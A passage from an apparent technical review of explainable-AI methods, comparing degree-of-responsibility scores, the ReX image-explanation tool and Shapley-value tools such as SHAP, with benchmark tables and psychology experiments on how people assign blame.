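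Responsiveness has no contingencies, so it offers no explanation to the 36.8% of applicants who needed several changes. Bertossi and colleagues added contingencies to COUNTER for applicants like these. Neither score indicates which way to change a feature, though the direction can matter. On another dataset, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 for whom the only income change that would lead to approval was a cut of at least $581.

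*Alignment of Explanation Scores in Data Management* (Azúa and Bertossi, 2025) examines when responsibility and the Banzhaf index must give the same ranking of the facts in a database that make a query true. Among queries that use each table only once, it identifies a class for which the two rankings agree on every database. For every other query of this kind, the rankings disagree on at least one database. These counterexamples require the analyst to treat some facts as fixed, and it is still unknown whether there is an equally sharp boundary without fixed facts.

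### Computing responsibility with logic

*Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) uses answer-set programming to find the input changes that responsibility scores are based on. The user writes rules, and a solver returns every set of conclusions that fits them. Here, the rules let the program change feature values one at a time until the label changes. Each solution is an altered input with a different label, and a further rule can limit the solutions to those with the fewest changes.

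Bertossi demonstrates the method on a small decision tree for whether to play tennis. For a sunny day with normal humidity and a weak wind, the tree outputs yes. The solver finds that the output changes to no if the humidity becomes high, or if the outlook becomes rain and the wind becomes strong. Humidity therefore has responsibility 1, and outlook and wind have ½ each.

Suppose rain and strong wind never occur together in this region. Adding one line to the program rules out that combination. Only the humidity solution remains, so outlook and wind are no longer causes. A bank could exclude impossible applicants in the same way, such as the one with a recent inquiry but no inquiries in the last six months.

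The programs compute the simpler score, which counts changes without averaging over values. *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification* (Bertossi and Reyes, 2021) also focuses on this score.

In 2026, Bertossi connected responsibility to consistency-based diagnosis, an older method for finding faulty parts in a machine. His example is a circuit with the same rule as the bank that requires a steady income and either a guarantor or both savings and collateral. Suppose an applicant has only income and savings, and the bank rejects them. To find the causes, we describe the rule and the application in logic, then add the false statement that the bank approved the applicant, which creates a contradiction. A diagnosis is a set of feature values that would remove the contradiction if reversed. The minimal diagnoses here are {guarantor}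 and {collateral}, so each missing item has responsibility 1.

The connection to diagnosis lets researchers use existing diagnosis algorithms to calculate responsibility, but so far it covers only yes-or-no features. Bertossi writes that extending responsibility to features with more values "is not trivial", and expects similar difficulties in extending the connection.

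## How does ReX use responsibility to explain image classifiers?

ReX avoids the problem of features with many values by treating each pixel as either visible, with its original colour, or masked, with a fixed neutral value. It only needs to run the classifier and read the label, so it also works on proprietary models whose internals are secret. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how ReX works and compares it with eight other tools.

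### What is enough to keep the label

In ReX, an explanation is a minimal set of pixels to which the classifier still gives the original label when a mask covers the rest of the image. For one photograph of a ladybug, less than 1% of the image was enough. A pixel's sufficient responsibility is again one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it.

ReX starts with a fully masked image and searches for pixels to restore to get the label back, whereas ordinary responsibility is about which pixels to remove from the full image to lose the label. Chockler and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same form. Suppose the classifier gives the fully masked image some label other than "ladybug". An explanation is then a minimal change set for the masked image, and the masking of the explanation's pixels is an actual cause of the missing "ladybug" label. Sufficient responsibility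 is therefore the ordinary degree of responsibility for the label's absence in the masked image.

"Enough" has a weaker meaning here than it had for loan applications, where a sufficient set had to guarantee the output whatever values the other features took. ReX tests a set against a single masked background, so checking it takes only one run of the classifier. But Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that the classifier labelled "ladybug" until they added 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (their paper gives both figures). The label then changed to "eft", a young newt, although the classifier labels the whole photograph "ladybug". Chockler and colleagues considered requiring a guarantee but rejected the idea because they find that it gives much less intuitive results for images.

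### From four rectangles to a ranking

Finding the exact scores is intractable, so ReX approximates them. With its default settings, it works roughly as follows:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles, which the paper calls superpixels.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible rectangles. There are 15, but one is the whole image, so this takes 14 new runs.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility score.
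4. Take the smallest combination that kept the label and cut its rectangles into four again. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one fully visible while dividing the other, then swap them.
5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels, or when all four have the same score.
6. Divide each rectangle's score equally among its pixels. Repeat the process from 20 random starting cuts and combine the results.
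7. Rank the pixels by score. Starting from a fully masked image, restore them in that order until the original label returns.

The paper's definition and its pseudocode disagree about step 3. The definition counts the rectangles that stay visible. The pseudocode counts the rectangles that we must mask before the label depends on the one we are scoring, which gives the ordinary degree of responsibility. Suppose only the two left-hand quarters of an image matter:

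| To keep the label, the classifier needs | Score of each left-hand quarter by the definition | Score by the pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| both left-hand quarters | ½ | 1 |
| either left-hand quarter | 1 | ½ |

This is the same reversal as between the AND and OR classifiers. The paper's worked example gives ½ in the first case, so the definition is probably the intended version. Both versions give the right-hand quarters a responsibility of 0, so the search continues on the left. They can still rank pixels differently, as sufficient and ordinary responsibility did for A ∨ (B ∧ C).

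ReX makes O(2ˢnN) calls to the classifier, where s is the number of pieces in each cut, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of starting cuts. The number of calls therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas trying every set of pixels would take exponentially many calls. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, with s = 4 and N = 20, 2ˢnN is about 16 million. With its default settings, ReX should need far fewer calls because it follows only the smallest successful combination. If each round shrinks the region to a quarter of its size, seven rounds are enough, and 20 starting cuts take about 2,000 calls, plus those needed to restore the pixels at the end.

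The search assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles, so it could miss an explanation whose pixels are scattered among unimportant ones. Chockler and colleagues accept that this can happen, especially with images designed to fool a classifier, but say they do not encounter it in practice. The final set always receives the right label, but it may not be minimal, because the last step can keep pixels that later additions have made unnecessary. The researchers describe their sets as very close to minimal on real images. Their evidence is that the sets are small, but this doesn't show that they are close to minimal, because nobody knows how small the smallest sets are.

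Like the Shapley value, ReX uses an average, but it averages over random cuts of the image instead of orders. The average is part of the Shapley value's definition, while ReX uses it to limit the influence of any one cut. Averaging still changes what ReX's scores mean. If the smallest explanation of a 224-by-224 image contains 1,700 pixels, each of those pixels has an exact sufficient responsibility of 1/1,700, so their exact scores would all be equal. The peaks in ReX's maps come from the approximation. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) reports that responsibility tends to concentrate on the pixels that occur most often in successful combinations. This is closer to counting the explanations that contain a pixel, as the Holler–Packel index does, than to finding the smallest one.

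### The comparison with SHAP and other tools

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on three classifiers (ResNet50, ViT and ConvNeXt). They used three standard image datasets (ImageNet, VOC2012 and ECSSD) and made a fourth, "Photobombing", by placing black patches on ImageNet pictures where the patches would not change the label.

Among the tools compared with ReX, KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP estimate Shapley values. KernelSHAP uses only the model's outputs, while GradientSHAP also uses its gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image, RISE averages over random masks, and Grad-CAM uses the network's internal layers. All the tools ran at their default settings.

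None of the rivals produces a minimal sufficient set, so the researchers applied ReX's last step to every tool's ranking. This is how much of an average ImageNet picture each ranking needed to recover the label:

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% |
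| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX had the smallest sets for all 12 pairs of classifier and image collection. The paper's introduction says ReX's explanations average 3% to 5% of the image. That is true for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but the averages for ViT range from 14% to 22%.

The researchers also measured how the classifier's confidence changes along each ranking. The insertion score is the average confidence while restoring pixels to a masked image, starting with the top-ranked ones, and a high score is good. The deletion score is the average confidence while masking pixels in the same order, and people usually regard a low score as good. Both are relative to the classifier's confidence in the whole image, so they can exceed 1. These are the ImageNet results:

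| Tool | Insertion: ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt | Deletion: ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.01 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| RISE | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

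ReX had the highest insertion score in 7 of the 12 pairs. LIME beat it on ViT for all four collections, so the paper's claim that ReX outperforms the other black-box tools on standard measures is too broad.

KernelSHAP's poor results are weak evidence about Shapley values. Its insertion and deletion scores differ by at most about 0.01 in all 12 pairs, as they would for a random ranking, because restoring or masking pixels in random order produces the same kinds of partly masked image. Chockler and colleagues suggest that explaining images is not a natural fit for KernelSHAP. A simpler explanation is that the tool did not reach a useful ranking at its default settings.

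GradientSHAP is a better test, and how it compares with ReX depends on the measure. It needs several times as many pixels as ReX to recover a label on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but it has the best (lowest) deletion score in 11 of the 12 pairs. A ranking scores well on size and insertion if it restores the label quickly, which is what ReX searches for. Deletion instead measures how quickly removing the top-ranked pixels destroys the label, which is closer to what ordinary responsibility measures.

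Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. On their photograph with four separate explanations for "starfish", ReX has an insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32, because the classifier can keep the label until the masking has damaged all four. On a photograph of a bison with one explanation, the deletion score is only 0.1. This is a good reason not to compare deletion scores across photographs, but it doesn't explain GradientSHAP's lead, since both tools ranked pixels in the same photographs. The quickest way to remove the label from an image with four explanations is to damage each of them a little, and a ranking that puts one whole explanation first is slow to do this.

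The paper also checks whether explanations fall on the right part of the picture. On VOC2012 with ResNet50, 64% of an average ReX explanation lay inside the outline people drew around the object, compared with at most 32% for any other tool. On ECSSD with the same classifier, Grad-CAM (67%) and LIME (65%) scored slightly higher than ReX (62%). On the Photobombing pictures, 96% to 97% of a ReX explanation lay outside the black patches, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools.

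ReX took about 4 seconds per image to rank the pixels and 6 seconds in total. LIME also took about 4 seconds to produce a ranking, RISE about 10 and the gradient-based tools about 3. Grad-CAM produced its ranking almost instantly, but extracting a sufficient set brought its total to about 4 seconds.

Other evaluations found similar sizes. Kelly and Chockler report that ReX's explanations averaged about 4% of the image with ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin, compared with 14% for LIME. Grad-CAM needed about 2,600 pixels on ResNet50 but 30,500 on Swin. Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on 15 classifiers and found averages from 5% for one version of ConvNeXt to 25% for an Inception model. For every classifier, the sets were larger when the label was wrong. These studies all involve ReX's developers or their colleagues at King's College London, so they show that the results are repeatable but are not an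 independent check.

### What a masked image can tell us

A picture that is 97% blank looks very different from the photographs a classifier learned from. The label it receives may therefore reflect how the classifier handles strange inputs rather than what the classifier used in the original photograph. ReX's developers acknowledge this difference. Kelly and colleagues say that virtually every image ReX creates is outside the training distribution, and Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, call this highly likely for masked images in general.

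Kelly and colleagues reply that the classifiers still label these images sensibly, and that ReX's sets almost always lie inside or overlap the outline of the object. The sets are therefore unlikely to be arbitrary. But overlapping the outline is an easy test to pass, and on VOC2012 36% to 45% of the average ReX explanation lay outside it. The researchers also suggest that the size of a set indicates how well a classifier handles masked images. If so, size is an ambiguous measure, because an Inception model that needs 25% of a picture may use more of the original photograph than ConvNeXt does, or may only be worse at classifying fragments.

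Chockler and colleagues also argue that a partly covered image is a valid input, because objects often hide part of a scene and covering a cat's ear doesn't change the pixels that show its eye. They use this to defend the assumption that pixels are causally independent, which Chockler and Halpern had described in 2024 as generally untrue in practice. The two claims concern different things. An ear and an eye appear together in a photograph because the cat had both, but anyone with the image file can change one without the other. *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026) makes the same point about audio classifiers, which work on data and not on the source of the sound. The argument justifies treating pixels as separate inputs, but it gives less support to the idea that a nearly blank image is realistic, since a lamp post in front of a bus hides much less than 97% of the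 scene.

The choice of masking value can also affect the result. ReX normally sets masked pixels to 0 after the classifier's preprocessing, so they need not be black. In the two-condition loan example, the applicant has good credit (1) and a low balance (0), and the bank requires both to be 1. If a masked feature counts as 0, the bank rejects even a fully masked application, so the only explanation is the empty set and both features have a sufficient responsibility of 0. If a masked feature counts as 1, the bank approves the fully masked application, and restoring the low balance brings back the rejection. The balance then has a sufficient responsibility of 1, which matches its score earlier in the report.

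Kelly and Chockler's 2025 paper allows the mask to be another image instead of a single value, and defines a stricter explanation that must keep the label under every masking in a set. They prove that when the set includes every possible input, the result is the guarantee that researchers use for loan applications. A user could therefore choose how strong a guarantee to require. Their experiments still masked pixels with 0.

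Stopping as soon as the label returns causes two further problems. First, the classifier may have very little confidence in the label. For one photograph of a washbasin, its confidence was 60% on the whole image but only 4% on the sufficient set, which was enough because every other label scored even lower. Second, adding the next few pixels may change the label again, as it did for the ladybug. Kelly and Chockler (2026) call ReX's stopping rule unstable for this reason. Their audio version requires the label to last for several more steps and the classifier to keep at least half its original confidence. That would be a sensible default for images too, although it would make the explanations larger.

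### Several explanations, and complete ones

A single explanation can hide a classifier's mistake. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes MultEX, which extracts several explanations from one responsibility map. In a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "tennis racket", two of the explanations included part of the racket. A third was a piece of the player's shorts, and the classifier was slightly more confident in it (0.25) than in the other two (about 0.23). Someone who saw only one of the first two would have had no reason to doubt the classifier.

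An image can have far too many explanations to list, so MultEX lets the user decide how much they may overlap. An earlier tool, SAG, can return thousands of explanations for one image because it accepts any group of patches whose probability for the label exceeds a threshold, even if another label has a higher probability. MultEX requires the label to be the classifier's top prediction. In the reported tests, it still finds more explanations than SAG.

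ReX can also look for pixels that are necessary for the label. Kelly and Chockler define necessary sets as the minimal change sets of the original image, with masking as the change, so these sets address the but-for question that sufficient responsibility leaves out. A set is complete if it keeps the label by itself, masking it changes the label, and no smaller part of it meets both conditions. Masking the complete set also shows how the classifier labels the rest of the picture. In one photograph of a colobus monkey, the complete set was around the muzzle, and masking it changed the label to "guenon", another monkey. The classifier had apparently used the muzzle to tell the two apart.

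A complete set alone does not distinguish necessity from sufficiency. When ten features all equal 1 and the masking value is 0, the AND and OR classifiers have the same single complete set, all ten features, but different sufficient sets. So it matters that Kelly and Chockler report the sufficient set as well.

A 1-complete set must reproduce the classifier's original confidence as well as its label. These sets are much larger. For the washbasin, the complete set raised the confidence from 60% to 76%, so the tool had to add pixels that lowered it again. The final set covered 82% of the image. On average, 1-complete sets covered 53% of the image with ReX's ranking, 54% with LIME's and 59% with Grad-CAM's. ReX therefore loses most of the size advantage it has when sets only have to reproduce the label.

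### Scans, sounds and tables

The masking problem recurs with medical images, because a classifier may well label a blank scan "no tumour". The explanation would then be empty, like that of the rejected loan. Chockler and Halpern also point out that a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious way to rank the pixels of a healthy scan. They suggest explaining its label with a grid of pixels that could not belong to a tumour, spaced too closely for the smallest tumour to fit between them. This works for brain scans because tumours appear lighter than the surrounding tissue, but it would not explain why a photograph contains no cat, since cats come in many colours.

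Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, instead ask what change to an image would make a classifier stop labelling it healthy. Their program finds the most similar image that the classifier labels as diseased and takes the pixel values from that image's ReX explanation. It then moves a small patch of the healthy-labelled image towards those values until the label changes, enlarging the patch if necessary. With complete explanations, the program changed the label of 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin lesion images while keeping the images within set distances of the originals. On the skin lesion images, two generative models succeeded more often than the program when larger changes were allowed, but they could alter the whole image.

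The altered scans show what the classifier would label as disease and are not meant to look like real disease. They could help a clinician find out why the classifier missed a tumour, but the researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find them useful. The method uses what was enough for one label to find what would change another, which also brings ReX back to the question behind ordinary responsibility.

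FreqReX, Kelly and Chockler's tool for sound, treats the frequencies in a recording as the features. Removing a frequency leaves silence at that frequency, which is a better masking value than the artificial colour an image tool uses. They tested FreqReX on eight classifiers of musical genre and sung emotion. Changing one of about 240,000 frequencies, chosen with the help of the responsibility scores, changed the label 58% of the time, and changing five did so 78% of the time. They also combined several sufficient sets from different recordings of a genre. The result did not sound like music, but the classifiers still recognised the genre, so an explanation of this kind can be accurate about the classifier and still make no sense to a listener.

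Chockler and colleagues list tabular data, time series and spectroscopy as future uses of ReX, but not text. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) have already adapted ReX to tables of yes-or-no features. Their tool, B-ReX, marks a masked feature as "unassigned" instead of choosing 0 or 1. This solves the problem with the rejected loan, because a low balance settles the decision even if the credit is unassigned, but good credit doesn't settle it if the balance is unassigned.

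They trained neural networks to compute random logical formulas and measured how far each tool's scores were from the exact degrees of responsibility, with 0 meaning a perfect match. For formulas with ten features that included NOT and "exactly one of", B-ReX scored 0.07, integrated gradients 0.11 and a sampling estimate of the Shapley values 0.27. The comparison favours B-ReX because it measures the tools against responsibility, which is what B-ReX is designed to estimate. Even exact SHAP scores would not match perfectly on A ∨ (B ∧ C), because SHAP ranks A first while all three features have equal responsibility.

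A second test is fairer because it uses the relevant features that other researchers had identified for each output. The test measures how often a tool's top features exactly match the relevant ones. B-ReX beat the Shapley estimate on all four types of formula, including by 99% to 88% on formulas built from AND. On the hardest type, which requires exactly one feature from each of two pairs to be true, B-ReX matched 64% of the time and the Shapley estimate 54%. Two gradient-based tools did better than both, with 77% and 73%.

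## Which measure fits the way people assign responsibility?

A rejected customer who asks "why?" means the word in its everyday sense, so how people answer such questions is evidence of what the customer wants to know. Supporters of both measures cite such evidence. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, favors Chockler and Halpern's measure partly because it predicted people's ratings better than its rivals did in an experiment. Lundberg and Lee asked online workers to explain the output of two very simple models, and reported that the answers matched Shapley values more closely than other tools' scores.

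Evidence about how people assign responsibility cannot settle which measure is correct, because people apply different standards on different occasions. Participants in experiments usually hold someone less responsible if other people's actions would have led to the same result anyway. But Chockler and Halpern cite a principle of American injury law under which a defendant is no less responsible when another wrongdoer also caused the injury. People can also be wrong about what a program depends on. Most of the experiments ask about team members, whom participants may also judge for carelessness or lack of skill.

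### Blame in a counting game

*Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) reports the first experimental test of the Chockler–Halpern measure. Each of 69 participants played ten rounds of a game with three computer players. The participant had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram, then saw every player's error and rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. For some participants the team won if the errors added up to no more than 6, for others if nobody was off by more than 2, and for the rest if at least one player was exactly right.

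The researchers compared three models. The matching model bases responsibility on the size of a player's error, the counterfactual model is the but-for test, and the structural model is degree of responsibility multiplied by 10. These are their predictions for a loss when nobody may be off by more than 2:

| Player | Error | Matching | But-for | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
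| Toby | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mark | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kathy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The median correlation with a participant's ratings was 0.61 for degree of responsibility, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. Degree of responsibility fitted 52 participants best, and matching fitted the other 17 best. But participants assigned more blame for larger errors even when the difference in size could not have affected the result, as with John's error of 4 and Toby's error of 3.

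The game provides little evidence about Shapley values. In the round above, the corrected Shapley value gives John and Toby half the blame each, so on a ten-point scale it makes the same predictions as degree of responsibility. Splitting the blame equally among everyone who missed the target also makes the same predictions.

### Several routes to a win

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, designed team tasks that could rule out equal splitting. In the first, 83 students read about four chefs on a cooking show. Two chefs made starters, one made the main course and one made the dessert. The team needed a good main course, a good dessert and at least one good starter.

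If three chefs fail and one succeeds, equal splitting gives each failed chef a third of the blame, regardless of which chef succeeded. Participants instead gave a failed starter chef 5.43 on a seven-point scale when only the main course succeeded, and 4.46 when only the other starter did. In a computer game with the same structure, 61 other students gave 6.00 and 3.69 out of 10. Degree of responsibility predicts the direction of this difference, with values of ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second.

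That ¼ depends on a contingency in which the good starter turns bad while the main course and dessert turn good, and only the original version of actual causation allows this. Under minimal change sets, the second bad starter is not a cause of the loss, just as the missing collateral was not a cause of the small-loan rejection. Participants may reason according to the original version, or they may just blame a chef for cooking badly.

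When all four chefs failed, each had responsibility ⅓, but participants blamed the main-course and dessert chefs more than the starter chefs. Zultan and colleagues explain this by counting routes. A starter chef becomes decisive in only one way, if the main course and dessert both succeed. The dessert chef becomes decisive if the main course and either starter succeed, which makes two ways. Their revised score combines the routes:

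N = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

Here n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of changes along each route. For the dessert chef, N = 1/(½ + ½) = 1, so the score rises to ½. With a single route the formula gives the original degree of responsibility, and a but-for cause still scores 1.

A third experiment, with 40 American participants, used a team that wins if D succeeds and either C succeeds or A and B both do. The researchers did not test Shapley values, but the corrected Shapley value is easy to calculate for these situations:

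| Who succeeded | Player | Average blame (0–20) | Degree of responsibility | Multiple-route score | Corrected Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | A | 13.00 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1/12 |
| nobody | B | 13.35 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1/12 |
| nobody | C | 15.35 | ½ | ½ | 3/12 |
| nobody | D | 19.25 | ½ | 0.60 | 7/12 |
| only B | A | 12.08 | ½ | ½ | 2/12 |
| only B | C | 11.87 | ½ | ½ | 2/12 |
| only B | D | 19.08 | ½ | 0.67 | 8/12 |

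When nobody succeeds, degree of responsibility misses the difference between C and D, while the other two scores rank all four players correctly. C received less blame once B had succeeded, which surprised the researchers because none of their models predicted it. The Shapley value does predict it, because B's success makes A a closer substitute for C and lowers C's share from 3/12 to 2/12. All three scores wrongly predict that A's blame would rise.

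The Shapley value is worse at matching the size of the differences. When nobody succeeded, participants gave A about two-thirds as much blame as D, but A's Shapley share is one-seventh of D's. Participants also didn't treat blame as a fixed amount to divide, since the four ratings add up to about three times the maximum for one player.

Counting routes makes the measure more like the indices that add up minimal change sets, but it is not an average. An extra route can only raise a player's score, and a player can never score higher than a but-for cause, however many routes it has. In the loan example where Deegan–Packel ranked income above the guarantor, the multiple-route score is 1 for the guarantor and ¾ for income.

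### How much a player mattered beforehand

If several bystanders watch an attack that any one of them could have stopped, each is a but-for cause of the harm and has a degree of responsibility of 1, however many there are. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) argue in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* that people hold a lone bystander more responsible than one of several because the lone bystander was more critical, meaning more important to the outcome before anyone acted.

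Forty participants rated how critical a player was in various team games, and then how responsible the same player was once the results were known. One model of the criticality ratings was expected pivotality, the chance that the player's success will decide the result if each teammate is equally likely to succeed or fail. This is the Banzhaf index of the team's rule, and it correlated 0.62 with the ratings. The other model, a simple heuristic, correlated 0.97 with them. It gives a player a score of 1 if the team cannot win without that player, and otherwise divides the 1 among the players who can replace each other.

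Participants' responsibility ratings were hard for every measure to match. The table shows the scores of each of two players. For SHAP, each player succeeds half the time, and the table leaves out the sign:

| Result | The team needs | Degree of responsibility | Sufficient responsibility | Corrected Shapley value | SHAP | Participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both succeed | both players | 1 | ½ | ½ | ⅜ | higher |
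| both succeed | either player | ½ | 1 | ½ | ⅛ | lower |
| both fail | both players | ½ | 1 | ½ | ⅛ | higher |
| both fail | either player | 1 | ½ | ½ | ⅜ | lower |

Degree of responsibility and SHAP correctly predict participants' judgments for wins but not for losses. Sufficient responsibility is correct only for losses, and the corrected Shapley value predicts no difference. Participants seem to have based their judgments on whether the team needed the player, regardless of what happened afterwards.

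A lender would have good reason not to assign responsibility the way people do. If an applicant had neither a steady income nor a guarantor, people would, by analogy with the losses, assign more responsibility to the missing income at a bank that requires both than at one that accepts either. But a steady income alone would get the loan approved only at the second bank.

Across all the games, degree of responsibility correlated 0.77 with the responsibility ratings, the but-for test 0.74 and the criticality heuristic 0.67. A weighted sum of the heuristic and degree of responsibility reached 0.90. Replacing degree of responsibility with the but-for test lowered this only to 0.89, so the overall fit hardly depends on counting the changes needed to make a player decisive. Better evidence for this counting comes from four games in which the player was equally critical. The average rating was 48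 in the game where it took two changes to make the player decisive, 58 where it took one, and 82 and 90 in the two games where it took none. The but-for test would assign the player no responsibility in either of the first two games.

Participants also distinguished between but-for causes. They gave a decisive player more credit when it would have taken three changes to make that player no longer decisive (84) than when it would have taken one (72).

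Some formulas for criticality average over contingencies. Lagnado and colleagues mention an alternative to the heuristic that measures how far the team's chance of winning falls if the player fails, as a proportion of its chance if the player succeeds. Like expected pivotality, this measure averages over what the teammates might do, but its predictions are almost identical to the heuristic's. The poor fit of expected pivotality is therefore not evidence against averaging in general.

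Baier and colleagues observe that degree of responsibility is designed for comparisons across models, while their Shapley-based value compares players within one model. The ratings partly support this. The Shapley value did better at ranking teammates in one game, and degree of responsibility did better at comparing wins under different rules. Other measures may also do well. *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution* proposes one that predicted people's perceptions in a laboratory experiment.

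### Unusual causes

A receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrator each take one. If department policy lets only administrators take pens, people tend to say the professor caused the problem. They are less inclined to say so if the policy lets both take pens. Under either policy, each person has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a corrected Shapley value of ½.

In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock argue that no definition based only on the equations can reproduce such judgements. For example, the unneeded antidote has the same equations as the forest fire that needs only one spark, but people judge the two cases differently. Halpern's 2008 proposal used normality to decide which contingencies count. Graded causation also uses it to rank causes, by comparing the most normal situation in which the outcome depends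 on each cause. A day when the professor obeys the policy is more normal than what happened, so the professor's act ranks higher.

"Normal" here covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. Critics may object that this makes causation subjective. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations remain objective once someone has chosen the variables, and that people use actual causation to assign responsibility afterwards. They admit that mixing the two senses can do harm, as when schools forced left-handed children to write with their right hands. An explanation that singles out an applicant's unusual feature values could similarly imply that being unusual is wrong.

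Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, start from the idea that people imagine alternatives at random, and imagine normal ones more often. Their measure is

strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

where P reflects how normal each alternative seems. If the outcome needs both C and another cause, C's necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is the probability of the other cause. If either is enough and both occurred, C's necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1. The measure therefore predicts that an abnormal cause should seem stronger when the outcome needs both causes, and weaker when either is enough.

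The second prediction was new, and the researchers tested it in two experiments. In one story, a motion detector goes off when Billy and Suzy enter a room, and Billy either has permission to be there or does not. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused it to go off. The first experiment, with 426 participants in the analysis, varied whether someone broke a rule. The second, with 370, varied how likely an event was. The last two columns assume that the other cause has a probability of ½, and that the cause in question has a probability of ½ if normal and 1/10 if abnormal:

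| The outcome needs | This cause is | Rating: rules | Rating: likelihood | Icard's measure | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both causes | normal | 3.37 | 4.58 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| both causes | abnormal | 5.61 | 5.58 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| either cause | normal | 4.18 | 4.67 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| either cause | abnormal | 3.25 | 3.89 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Icard and colleagues did not test SHAP, but it uses population frequencies, so its scores, like human judgements and unlike degree of responsibility, depend on how common a cause is. SHAP scores a rare cause higher when the outcome needs both causes, which matches how people judge. It also scores a rare cause higher when either cause is enough, which does not match, and RESP has the same fault.

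Blame is an unlikely explanation for the lower ratings, because participants judged a rule-breaker to be less of a cause than someone who had obeyed the rules. The second experiment is somewhat weaker evidence, since the researchers excluded 110 of its 480 participants for misunderstanding the story. *Following the FAD* presents evidence that the Halpern–Pearl definition and even two theories that add normality fail to match ordinary judgements in variations on one simple scenario. It proposes a repair for the two theories with normality.

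### Dividing credit and explaining a model

Direct tests of the Shapley value have mostly asked people to divide something. In one of Lundberg and Lee's two tasks, three men together earn $1 for each question the highest scorer answers correctly. Their scores are 5, 4 and 0, so they earn $5. The Shapley shares are $3, $2 and nothing. The first man's degree of responsibility for the $5 total is 1 and the others' is 0, which is a poor guide to sharing the money. But Lundberg and Lee did not test degree of responsibility. They compared SHAP only with two other attribution tools, LIME and DeepLIFT.

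In an economics experiment, three people earned baskets of items by answering trivia questions, and impartial outsiders divided money among them according to the baskets' value. The outsiders' choices fell between an equal split and the Shapley value. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. Both tasks involve dividing a total, unlike the task in which participants rated teammates on separate scales.

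In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) argue against SHAP by appealing to intuition about an imaginary bank that checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is male, and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit and is rejected. They consider it clear that her gender, not her credit, was the cause, whereas SHAP divides the responsibility roughly evenly. But in a two-layer model, degree of responsibility also gives each feature ½, because both would have to change for Alice to be accepted. Gender becomes the only cause if the model includes a variable for failing the credit check and we freeze it at "no". The example is therefore a stronger argument for modelling the bank's procedure than for choosing degree of responsibility over SHAP.

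A more useful experiment would show people the same rejected application with either SHAP scores or degrees of responsibility, and ask them to predict which changes would lead to approval. It is unclear whether anyone ran such a comparison in 2025 or 2026. Asking only which explanation they preferred would not be enough, because someone can find an explanation natural and still change the wrong feature.

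## Can the two be combined when causes depend on one another?

A customer working out which changes would lead to approval also has to consider that one change can cause another. The two-layer model of a classifier leaves out these effects.

Suppose a bank's program looks only at savings and approves anyone whose savings are high. Income affects savings, and savings settle the decision. Half the population has a high income, and at either income level there are three kinds of people:

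- 60% are responsive savers, whose savings are high if their income is high and low if it is low.
- 20% are constant savers, whose savings are high whatever they earn.
- 20% are non-savers, whose savings are low whatever they earn.

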